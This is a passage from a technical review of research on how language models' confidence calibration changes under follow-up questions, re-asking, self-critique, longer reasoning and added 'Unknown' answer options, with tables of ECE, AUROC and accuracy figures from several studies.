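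They correctly describe the model as increasingly overconfident, but its confidence had probably fallen. If all the miscalibration was overconfidence, average confidence fell by 12 points, from about 87% before the follow-up to 75% after it, while accuracy fell by 25 points.

Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over ten rounds when the original question was repeated instead, and calibration worsened much less than with "Are you sure?". GPT-3.5 began every reply to "Are you sure?" with an apology, but only 44% of its replies to the repeated question. Krishna and colleagues suspect that apologizing led the model to change its answer. But the repeated question also included an instruction to consider the relevant facts, which may explain why repetition helped here and did nothing for Tran's trivia errors.

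Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, turned this kind of measurement into a metric, ECE@T, which is the ordinary ECE computed only from the answers at turn T. ECE@1 therefore describes first answers, and ECE@2 describes answers after one follow-up. They sent persuasive messages to three small open models and compared several confidence measures. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the ECE of sequence likelihood rose from 0.064 to 0.264. On average over three datasets, in 23.7% of the conversations where this model's likelihood rose, it had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

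Their tests included Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the same model and dataset as in Tran's main experiment:

| Measure | *Not One Belief*, first turn | Second turn | Zhang, Li and colleagues, first turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.436 | 0.582 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.241 | 0.334 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.314 | 0.383 |

Both studies found that likelihood became less well calibrated, but their results for stated confidence differ, probably because it started above accuracy in one study and below it in the other. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% while stated confidence stays the same. The gap between them grows from 30 to 45 points if stated confidence is 90%, but shrinks from 30 to 15 if it is 30%. In Tran's conversations, stated confidence was far below accuracy, which is unusual because models are more often overconfident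 when they state a number. The two studies' prompts for eliciting that number must have differed enough to reverse the result.

Much of likelihood's loss of calibration depends on computing it with the earlier conversation in context. Zhang, Li and colleagues also computed the likelihood of each later turn's answer given only the original question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the ECE at the second turn from 0.264 to 0.081, and the ECE was only 0.094 at the fifth. A developer with access to token probabilities can compute likelihood this way without training anything.

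Their own remedy, MTCal, does need training. It averages the model's last-layer activations and feeds them to a small two-layer network that outputs a confidence. The researchers can't train the network directly on ECE, because ECE jumps when an answer moves between bins and so has no smooth gradient. Instead, they sort the training answers from each turn into bins by likelihood, compute each bin's accuracy, and train the network to output the accuracy of the bin an answer fell into. The loss is the squared difference between that accuracy and the network's confidence, averaged over the turns of each conversation and then over all conversations.

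Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, MTCal's ECE@2 was between 0.023 and 0.092, compared with 0.155 to 0.495 for raw likelihood. It's less clear how well MTCal separates right answers from wrong ones, since a network trained to output group averages can reach a low ECE without separating them. For Llama on TriviaQA, the Brier score over all turns improved from 0.222 to 0.200, while a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy would score 0.25 at worst. MTCal needs a model's activations and a set of questions with known answers, so users of closed models can't apply it.

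### When a new turn brings a hint

Asking a question again adds a turn but no new evidence, and a good confidence signal should distinguish such a turn from one that adds evidence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, using guessing games and quiz questions. Each turn gave the model another clue, for example that a mystery city is inland, then that it has a tropical climate. After every clue, the model gave its best guess and the researchers measured its confidence.

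Conversations varied in length, so they grouped answers by the fraction of the clues seen so far and not by confidence. For $B$ such groups, their metric is

$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

InfoECE measures whether confidence tracks accuracy as clues arrive. It is weak evidence about individual answers because overconfidence on one question can cancel underconfidence on another at the same stage. The researchers therefore also checked how consistently confidence rose within each conversation.

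Most signals were poorly calibrated. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, where only 18.6% of guesses were right, InfoECE was 0.66 for stated confidence, 0.80 for P(True) and 0.57 for vote share. A new score, P(Sufficient), reached 0.05. It uses the same forced choice as P(True), but the question is whether the clues so far are enough to show that the guess is the only correct answer. A lucky early guess can therefore get a low score, which is appropriate when many cities still fit the clues. However, in the version with yes-or-no clues, P(Sufficient) did slightly worse than P(True) for Qwen2.5-72B.

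To separate the effect of new information from that of a longer conversation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the newest clue with an empty exchange, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". Real clues changed confidence significantly in 27 of 40 combinations of model, game and signal, and empty exchanges did so in 18. In the city game, one empty exchange raised P(True) by 14.6 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 11.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

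P(Sufficient) more often fell after an empty exchange. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, for example, it fell from 14.3% to 3.0%. The researchers read this as evidence that it tracks information. But for Qwen2.5-72B in the same game, it fell almost as much after an empty exchange (11.8 points) as after a real clue (13.0 points), so even this signal didn't always distinguish empty exchanges from real clues.

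### The same answer under a different prompt

Part of an apparent change in confidence can come from the prompt used to measure it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect with five open models and four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they read its token probabilities.

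The same answers had different token scores in two contexts. One context was the question alone, and the other was the full prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The average token score was 0.149 with the question alone and 0.732 with the full prompt, and the AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both contexts, so on average it ranked answers better than token probability did with the question alone, but worse than token probability did with the full prompt.

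The change barely affected average ECE, which was 0.309 in the first context and 0.308 in the second. But token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset in the first context, and too high in all 20 in the second. In eight combinations, whichever of the two signals had the lower ECE in the first context had the higher ECE in the second.

The instruction mattered much more than the position of the answer. Asking for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, produced most of the shift. Kim and Kang didn't test conversations with several turns, but every follow-up changes the text that precedes the next answer. Likelihood rose by 0.14 after Tran's re-ask, which is small compared with the shift from changing the prompt when the answer stayed the same.

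Stated confidence also depended on the form of the answer. When the researchers supplied an answer and asked only for a probability, TriviaQA's standard form of the right answer got 11.4 points more confidence than another accepted spelling. The right answer got only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs the wrong answer got the higher number.

### Suggestibility

The small margin between right and wrong answers fits what Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call *suggestibility*. A model's confidence in a claim rises because the claim is already in its context. In their example, a model that knows little about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, even though the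 two can't both be 60% likely.

The contradiction provides a way to correct the numbers. Suppose suggestibility multiplies the model's underlying confidence in each competing claim by about the same factor. If the claims cover all the possibilities, the underlying confidences add up to 1, so the sum of the stated ones estimates the factor. Dividing by it gives

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\ \sum_{c} f(c)\bigr)}$$

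where $f(c)$ is the stated confidence in claim $c$, and the sum covers the original claim $c_0$ and its rivals. With two birth years at 60% each, the sum is 1.2 and each drops to 50%. If a third year also gets 60%, all three drop to 33%. The maximum in the formula leaves the original number alone when the rivals attract little confidence.

The model generates the rival answers itself and rates each one in a separate context. A second, smaller model gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer. Without this reweighting, expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA rose from 0.171 to 0.358 for Qwen3-8B.

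Wang and Stengel-Eskin checked whether suggestibility is stronger where the model knows less. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence over the competing answers had a higher mean and median on the questions it got wrong, though many wrong answers got a confidence near zero. On the same dataset, normalising lowered the ECE of P(True) from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. Averaging the normalised score with vote share lowered ECE to 0.097 and raised AUROC to 0.879, using ten model calls per question. Vote share alone did not match these figures even with 100 samples.

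This method also asks the model again, but about the alternative answers, each in a clean context. Asking again in the same conversation leaves the first answer in view, where suggestibility can inflate the model's confidence in it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer when it could see that answer and received no advice, and seeing the answer raised its confidence. The models tested in the paper also gave opposing advice more weight than the advice's stated accuracy justified. Wang and Stengel-Eskin think "Are you sure?" works as a suggestion too.

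A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On all three of their confidence measures, models were more confident in answers presented as their own, and worse calibrated as a result. The difference should have gone the other way if deference to the user were the main influence. The researchers recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking the model how likely it is to be right.

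## A second attempt triggered by the model's own uncertainty

A program that can read a model's token probabilities can ask again only when the model was unsure. *Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-v3.2 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, and accuracy rose from 60.7% to 84.0%. Simply asking again did not produce a gain close to that in any of the earlier experiments. But the second prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the first did not allow.

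### From the first answer to the second

On the first pass, the model sees a question with ten options and replies with a single letter, at temperature zero. The program takes the probability of each letter at the answer position and rescales the ten numbers $p_1,\dots,p_{10}$ to add up to 1. It then computes two measures of doubt. One is the *maximum softmax probability*, which is just the probability of the top option. The other is entropy, computed here from the probabilities behind one answer instead of from the spread of many fresh samples. The program asks again if either measure crosses its threshold:

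$$-\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \ln p_i > \tau_H \quad\text{or}\quad \max_i p_i < \tau_p$$

Entropy can reach $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Sun first gives the main thresholds as $\tau_H = 0.8$ and $\tau_p = 0.6$, but later as 1.3 and 0.4. The choice affects whether some questions are re-asked. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.7. If one rival has the other 0.3, entropy is 0.61 and neither pair of thresholds triggers a second attempt. If the 0.3 is spread evenly over nine rivals, entropy is 1.27 and only the first pair triggers one. Overall accuracy, though, stayed between 83.7% and 84.3% across 16 pairs of thresholds, while the share of questions re-asked ranged from 53% to 76%.

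The second prompt repeats the question and shows the model its first answer. It also includes a fixed message that the model's output had high entropy and that it should discard the answer and solve the problem from first principles. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the first answer was right. The second answer is final, even if the model is still unsure.

In the main run, 7,347 questions (61.1%) triggered a second attempt:

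| | Right on second attempt | Wrong on second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 3,024 | 107 | 3,131 |
| Wrong at first | 2,912 | 1,304 | 4,216 |

The model corrected 69% of its wrong answers and changed 3.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy on these questions rose from 42.6% to 80.8%.

A program could also use the same trigger to abstain. It would then answer only the other 4,685 questions, with 38.9% coverage and 89.1% selective accuracy. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, and an abstention scores zero, the first answers to the uncertain questions are worth giving when $\lambda$ is below 3,131/4,216, or 0.74. For the second answers, the limit is 5,936/1,411, or 4.2. The second attempt therefore makes answering worthwhile for many users who should otherwise abstain, but not for someone whose $\lambda$ is 10.

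### Selection, wording or reasoning

Sun also re-asked all 12,032 questions, which gave 84.35% accuracy, only 0.32 points more than re-asking just the uncertain ones. Selection therefore saved calls but did not produce the gain. Selecting by uncertainty was still better than selecting at random, since re-asking a random 61% of the questions would on average have produced 61% of the full gain, or 14.4 points instead of 23.3. Sun reports that the selective method used 1.61 times as many calls as the baseline. The increase in tokens must be larger, because a worked solution is much longer than a one-letter answer.

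Re-asking did little to reduce confident mistakes. The model answered 510 of the 4,685 questions that did not trigger a second attempt incorrectly, and re-asking all 4,685 raised the number of right answers by only about 40.

To test the wording, Sun sent the re-ask instruction as the first and only prompt, with no earlier answer. Accuracy fell below the baseline, by an amount the paper doesn't give. Sun concludes that the gain depends on combining the model's first answer with a measured signal of uncertainty, but the controls don't establish this. Re-asking everything, without selecting for uncertainty, worked just as well. And in the wording control, Sun told the model to discard an earlier output that did not exist, which could easily have confused it.

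Sun did not test a single pass with an ordinary request to think step by step, which would show how much of the gain comes from extra reasoning. The baseline allowed only one letter and the second attempt allowed a worked solution, so extra reasoning is the simplest explanation for most of the gain. Results from DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner, another version of the model, support this explanation. It already reasons before its first answer, and it triggered a second attempt on only 21.0% of questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 31.7% to 44.6%, which adds about 2.7 points overall. Two Qwen3 models gained very little although they often triggered second attempts. Sun suggests that they may have seen the benchmark in training or had little room to improve.

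The baseline may also be too low. DeepSeek's first answers were right on 14.4% of history questions and 16.3% of law questions, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. In Sun's reference table, Llama 3 70B, an older and much smaller model, scores 56.9% and 39.9% on these subjects when it reasons step by step. Nearly every history and law question triggered a second attempt. Perhaps the model often failed to put its answer letter where the program looked for it, in which case the second attempt partly fixed a formatting problem. These two subjects make up 12% of the questions but 28% of the net gain.

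### Confidence after the second attempt

Sun reports no ECE, but the published averages allow a partial check.

| | Accuracy | Mean top probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 60.7% | 43.4% | 17.3 points |
| Uncertain questions re-asked | 84.0% | 51.9% | 32.2 points |
| All questions re-asked | 84.4% | 44.6% | 39.7 points |

ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average accuracy and average confidence, so it was at least 0.32 after the targeted second attempts. The model became a little more decisive but much more accurate, so its underconfidence, measured by this gap, nearly doubled. Its top probability also separated right answers from wrong ones less well. On the first pass, it averaged 0.554 for right answers and 0.249 for wrong ones. Afterwards, the averages were 0.539 and 0.409.

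I would not be safe to build much on these probabilities, however.

A letter that follows a worked solution usually gets a probability close to 1, so the average of 44.6% suggests that the program may have read the wrong token. The published Brier scores for right answers also equal exactly one minus the mean top probability, with the same standard deviation, and the paper's formula would not give that result. These problems make the experiment very weak evidence about calibration, though it is still good evidence about accuracy.

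### New computation or more justification

A second attempt adds no new facts, but it can still help when the answer follows from the question and takes several steps to work out. For example, whether 7,387 is prime depends only on the number itself. A model that must reply with one token has no room to try divisors, while a model that can write out its work may find that 83 × 89 = 7,387 and use that result in its answer. The 2,912 corrections in Sun's experiment fit this explanation, because reasoning that only justified the first answer could not have produced them.

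The opposing view is that a model often settles on an answer first and then writes reasons for it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this *hypothesis lock-in*. In their account, the first few tokens commit the model to a hypothesis, and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the text that follows adds support for it. Accuracy stays the same while confidence rises from $c$ to $c'$, so overconfidence grows by $c'-c$. This conclusion follows only if reasoning never replaces the first hypothesis, and they acknowledge that in real models it sometimes does.

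The paper's experiment doesn't support its lock-in theory. It used 47 trick questions, and the results across different lengths of reasoning come from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, whereas the theory predicts a rise. The paper also reports that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every length, which is impossible with an ECE that low.

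An experiment by Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tests the idea more directly. They took the written reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had GPT-4.1 cut every passage that explored an alternative or backtracked. What remained was a straight case for the final answer. The model then read the edited reasoning and gave an answer and a confidence. On TriviaQA, the results were:

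| Reasoning the model could see | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Only the case for the answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

The model was about as badly calibrated with one-sided reasoning as with no reasoning. With the complete reasoning, it was much better calibrated but had almost the same accuracy, so the improvement didn't come from better answers. Lock-in therefore seems a fair description of how one-sided reasoning affects confidence, but this model's reasoning became one-sided only after the researchers edited it.

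Yoon, Kim and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart on a set of factual questions (57.0% against 64.0%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The exact count may be wrong, because the published results for two of the reasoning models are identical in every column and one set is probably a copying error.

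Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory style. For GLM-4, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. But making a reasoning model continue by adding "Wait" after it had finished did not reliably improve calibration. This test is the closest of these to a second attempt, and its result suggests that how the model uses the extra tokens matters more than how many there are.

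### When longer reasoning makes confidence worse

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five question sets and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, but the results for individual datasets depended on whether the extra reasoning produced more correct answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more. A model that never learned a date can't derive it, so extra reasoning can do little except make a guess look better supported.

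On questions the models got wrong at every effort level, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, and the increase means the models became more confident in their wrong answers, as lock-in predicts. But this selection leaves out every question that extra reasoning corrected, so it can't show that longer reasoning does more harm than good.

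*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also found losses in accuracy in a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model read 300 statements from UN climate reports and guessed whether the scientists had marked each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence. Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and ended at 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. As the budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's ratings went from 6% too high to 21.3% too high. The test measures how well the model judges the scientists' confidence, not how confident it is in its own answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about calibration.

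Letting the same model search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning on this task. That is probably right, but the reports are public and the confidence label appears after each statement, so the model may have found the answer itself in some searches.

A model can also reach the right answer while reasoning and then drop it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compared normal stopping with an ideal rule that stops each chain of reasoning at its first correct answer, and found the ideal rule more accurate. Nobody could use that rule in practice, because it needs the answer key, and it also counts lucky guesses that the model later dropped as correct. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that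 wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. Hard questions could explain the second pattern, since they produce both more reasoning and more errors.

### Asking the model to review its own confidence

A second attempt can keep the first answer and re-estimate only the confidence in it. Mei and colleagues call this introspection. They opened a new session, showed the model the question along with the model's earlier reasoning and answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Accuracy can't change in this design, so any change in ECE comes from the confidence.

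The experiment used three prompts: a neutral one, one with instructions to find flaws in the reasoning, and a version of the second that hid the model's first confidence rating. On three harder datasets, the neutral prompt slightly raised average expected calibration error, and the two critical prompts lowered it. Calibration improved for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

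On one chemistry question that all three models got wrong, o3-mini started at 95% confidence and stayed there after the neutral review. Its confidence dropped to 75% when it was told to look for flaws, and to 80% when its first number was also hidden. Claude started at 90% and rose to 95% after each of the three prompts.

Asking a model for flaws in its answer may lower its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. That would lower an overconfident model's ECE without making its confidence a better guide to which answers are right. The study's two calibration measures, ECE and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin, can't rule this out. On StrategyQA, where the models were usually right, the prompt that hid the first confidence slightly raised ECE, as a general drop in confidence would.

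### Five rounds of self-critique

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, did measure discrimination, and over more rounds. They prompted the model to look for ambiguities and gaps in its reasoning, then revise both its answer and its confidence. They ran five rounds with four models on six datasets, and each round included all earlier results. Accuracy didn't improve noticeably. On factual questions, average ECE rose and average AUROC fell, but they report slight improvements in both measures on maths problems.

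Their detailed figures for two models with 7 billion parameters are less encouraging about maths. Each cell shows the value before and after self-critique:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single facts | 69.7% → 68.4% | 0.195 → 0.238 | 0.628 → 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Several facts combined | 65.1% → 62.9% | 0.226 → 0.238 | 0.612 → 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 37.8% → 37.4% | 0.609 → 0.610 | 0.571 → 0.578 |
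| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Single facts | 52.4% → 52.3% | 0.326 → 0.327 | 0.598 → 0.602 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Several facts combined | 58.5% → 57.6% | 0.261 → 0.278 | 0.559 → 0.541 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Maths | 65.1% → 65.1% | 0.480 → 0.516 | 0.274 → 0.271 |

ECE rose in all six rows, though by only 0.001 in two of them. The distilled model's AUROC of about 0.27 on maths is far below chance, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. Grading may be partly responsible, since Zong and colleagues required an exact match on open-ended questions, which can mark a right answer as wrong because of its format.

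Whether confidence rose or fell depended on the model. Over the five rounds, Llama became less confident on all the plotted datasets and Qwen became more confident, while the two distilled reasoning models mostly changed less. Qwen's rising confidence was no reason to trust its answers more. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose steadily as models repeatedly revised their own output. Recalibrating the confidence after every round worked better than recalibrating only once, at the start or the end.

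Training on another model's critiques worked better than self-critique. Zong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a smaller model's answer, its stated confidence and a reference solution, and had it explain whether the confidence was too high or too low. They then trained the smaller model on critiques for 2,000 questions. For the distilled DeepSeek model, ECE on questions that combine several facts fell from 0.261 to 0.176, and AUROC rose from 0.559 to 0.630. On single-fact questions, ECE rose from 0.326 to 0.333. The critiques were based on reference solutions, so they gave the model information about its mistakes that self-critique could not. Training only on the questions that combine facts also lowered the model's ECE on maths from 0.480 to 0.434, compared with 0.432 after training on maths itself.

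## Adding and removing an "Unknown" option in true/false questions

A model that can solve a logic question may answer "Unknown" when the prompt lists it as an option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this *abstention inflation* in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They also removed the option and made the models choose true or false, to test whether forced answers recover information the models had when they answered "Unknown".

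They used two sets of logic questions, in which each question gives some facts and a conclusion to judge. FLD contains artificial proofs of up to 20 steps, and FOLIO contains shorter problems in everyday language. They took 500 questions from each set, half true and half false, so every question had a definite answer. Three models wrote out their reasoning and then answered, first with only "True" and "False" as options and then with "Unknown" as a third. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

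| Model and questions | Accuracy, True/False only | Accuracy, "Unknown" added | Answered "Unknown" | Accuracy when choosing True or False despite the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
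| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models abstained on 34.5% of questions. (A partner company ran the models on its own servers, where they performed very differently from the public versions, so these figures may not hold for the models people normally use.)

Adding "Unknown" had little effect on four-option exam questions. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" on more than 7.4% of any set. GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% right on LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions, but chose "Unknown" on just 5.6% of them. So models don't choose "Unknown" simply because they are likely to get a question wrong. In logic problems, "Unknown" is a standard answer meaning that the facts don't settle the matter, while a four-option exam question nearly always includes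 a correct option.

### "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown"

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with other words. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" made no significant difference, and the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever it is called, and that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining.

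The prompts suggest a simpler explanation. When the researchers added the third option, they also changed the question from whether the conclusion was true or false to whether it was "true, false, or undetermined". They kept that wording in the "Cerulean" runs. The models therefore had three categories but ordinary labels for only two, so using "Cerulean" for "undetermined" was a sensible guess. A better test would have kept the original question and only added "Cerulean" to the list of answers.

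The wording of the option matters for some models. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images at different levels of visibility. In fog at 7.8 metres, one small Qwen model abstained on 85% of questions when the option gave the unclear image as the reason, but on only 53% when the option was "I don't know". Two other models abstained about equally often with both wordings.

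### Whether the reasoning reached an answer

Ling and colleagues argue that the models often work out the right answer and then override it at the last step. To test this, they had a smaller model classify the written reasoning as supporting the conclusion, contradicting it or leaving it open. The smaller model failed to find the correct label in 34.4% of cases without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it, so the reasoning seems to have changed much less than the final answers.

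But those averages include the questions the models still answered. When the models abstained, the reader found the right label 40.6% of the time and the opposite label 37.4% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this is no better than an even split.

Their two published examples don't fit a last-minute override either. In one, GPT-5.4-nano had to judge whether Jack is an iPhone. The facts included that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, and either a human or a phone. The correct label is False, but the model answered "Uncertain" because nothing in the facts made Jack an iPhone. This reasoning supports only the conclusion that the claim doesn't follow from the facts, though Ling and colleagues treat it as a refutation. To refute the claim, the model needed to work out that Jack is human and therefore not a phone, and it never did.

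In the other example, the model found a complete proof when it could only answer True or False, but stopped before finding one when "Unknown" was also available. The extra option seems to have shortened the model's search. That makes sense, since offering only True and False implies that the facts settle the question.

The researchers also examined Olmo-3-7B, an open model, with a *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to each earlier layer's activations to show which word the model would favour if it stopped there. Adding the option raised the log-odds of "Unknown" mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. At the final layer, the increase was 11.7 for a version trained on example instructions and responses, 5.4 for the base model, and 0.6 for a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Instruction tuning therefore seems to strengthen the effect in this model.

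The layer results are weak evidence that the model had a correct answer and overrode it. The new prompt named the word "Unknown" and explained when to choose it, which would make "Unknown" more probable even if the model had no correct answer to override. The researchers also didn't test whether the middle layers favoured the correct answer, and they say this test is still needed.

### Repeated draws, difficulty and model size

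When the researchers asked each question that had drawn an "Unknown" three more times, the models answered "Unknown" all three times on 66.1% of them. If every question in a set had the same chance of an "Unknown" answer, this would happen on only 8.2%. Abstention is clearly not random noise, but genuine doubt about particular questions would also produce repeated "Unknown" answers.

Abstention also rose with the number of steps in the proof (a rank correlation of 0.32), as would be expected if the models were less certain about harder problems. But it sometimes exceeded 20% even for proofs of one to three steps. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased abstention by at most 7.4 percentage points, and moving the "Unknown" option within the list changed it by at most 4.1.

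The models did distinguish questions with an answer from questions without one. On another 600 questions, where the facts left the conclusion open, they answered "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. If the two types were mixed equally, about 71% of their "Unknown" answers would be right.

In Google's Gemma 4 family, the instruction-tuned versions of the two smallest models were more accurate than the base versions but also abstained more, by 0.8 to 1.5 points on FLD for every point of accuracy gained. Tuning also improved accuracy in the two largest models but raised abstention very little. The gap in abstention was smaller for these models because larger tuned models abstained less and larger base models abstained more.

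### What forcing an answer recovers

For every question that got an "Unknown", Ling and colleagues continued the conversation and required True or False. The models were then right about 66% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. To estimate how many answers the models had known all along, the researchers suppose that they know a share $\alpha$ of the answers and guess the rest:

$$P(\text{right}) = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = 2P(\text{right}) - 1 \approx 0.32$$

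The 32% figure is not a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that came from the prompt, although they call it one. A model with weak evidence on every question could also be right 66% of the time without knowing any answer for certain.

Besides removing the "Unknown" option, the follow-up told the model to pay more attention and assured it that the question could be reasoned out. The model was therefore making a second attempt, with the added information that the question had an answer.

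On average, the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of questions, and adding the option reduced accuracy by 19.8 points. If the models did equally well on the remaining questions in both runs, they had originally answered about 57% (19.8/34.5) of the "Unknown" questions correctly. The same rough calculation gives between 55% and 60% for every row of the table. The models therefore seem to have abstained mostly on questions where they had been only slightly more accurate than chance. Some of the improvement to 66% probably came from the second attempt.

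Asking a model again while keeping the "Unknown" option can move its answers towards or away from "Unknown". Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, told five older models to review their answers to logic questions, half of which were undetermined. GPT-4o moved towards "Unknown". Its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 29.5% on the true and false questions and rose from 27.3% to 50.6% on the undetermined ones. Llama 3.1 8B moved away from "Unknown". Its accuracy rose from 17.9% to 57.7% on the true and false questions and fell from 85.8% to 19.9% on the undetermined ones. Overall accuracy fell for all five models, and each ended below the 50% it would have got by always answering "Unknown".

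### When forcing is worth the errors

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs $c$, and a right answer costs nothing. With the averages from the main experiment, 100 questions work out as follows:

| Procedure | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/False only | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0 | 20.6 |
| "Unknown" offered | 59.5 | 6.0 | 34.5 | 6.0 + 34.5c |
| "Unknown" offered, then an answer forced | 82.3 | 17.7 | 0 | 17.7 |

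Offering "Unknown" removed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The models were right on 59.5 of the 65.5 questions they still answered, or 91%, compared with 66% when they were forced to answer the rest. Whatever caused them to abstain, they did so on questions they were more likely to get wrong.

Forcing an answer has an expected loss of 0.34, so it is better than accepting "Unknown" only if $c$ is above 0.34. Accepting "Unknown" is therefore better if looking up the answer is a tenth as bad as an error, while forcing is better if an unanswered question is half as bad as a wrong answer. Allowing only True and False is better than offering "Unknown" without forcing if $c$ is above (20.6 − 6.0)/34.5, or about 0.42.

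These thresholds are averages over six very different combinations of model and question set. GPT-5.4-nano on FLD produced about a third of all the abstentions, and its forced answers were right only 52.5% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Forcing an answer in that combination is better only if $c$ is above 0.475. In the combination with the most accurate forced answers, 83.4% were right, so the threshold is about 0.17.

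A program that forces an answer after the model chooses "Unknown" should record that first response. It can then assign 91% confidence to answers the model gave without first choosing "Unknown" and 66% to those it was forced to give. Used as a confidence signal, this record has an AUROC of about 0.69, calculated from these averages.

### Abstention on factual questions

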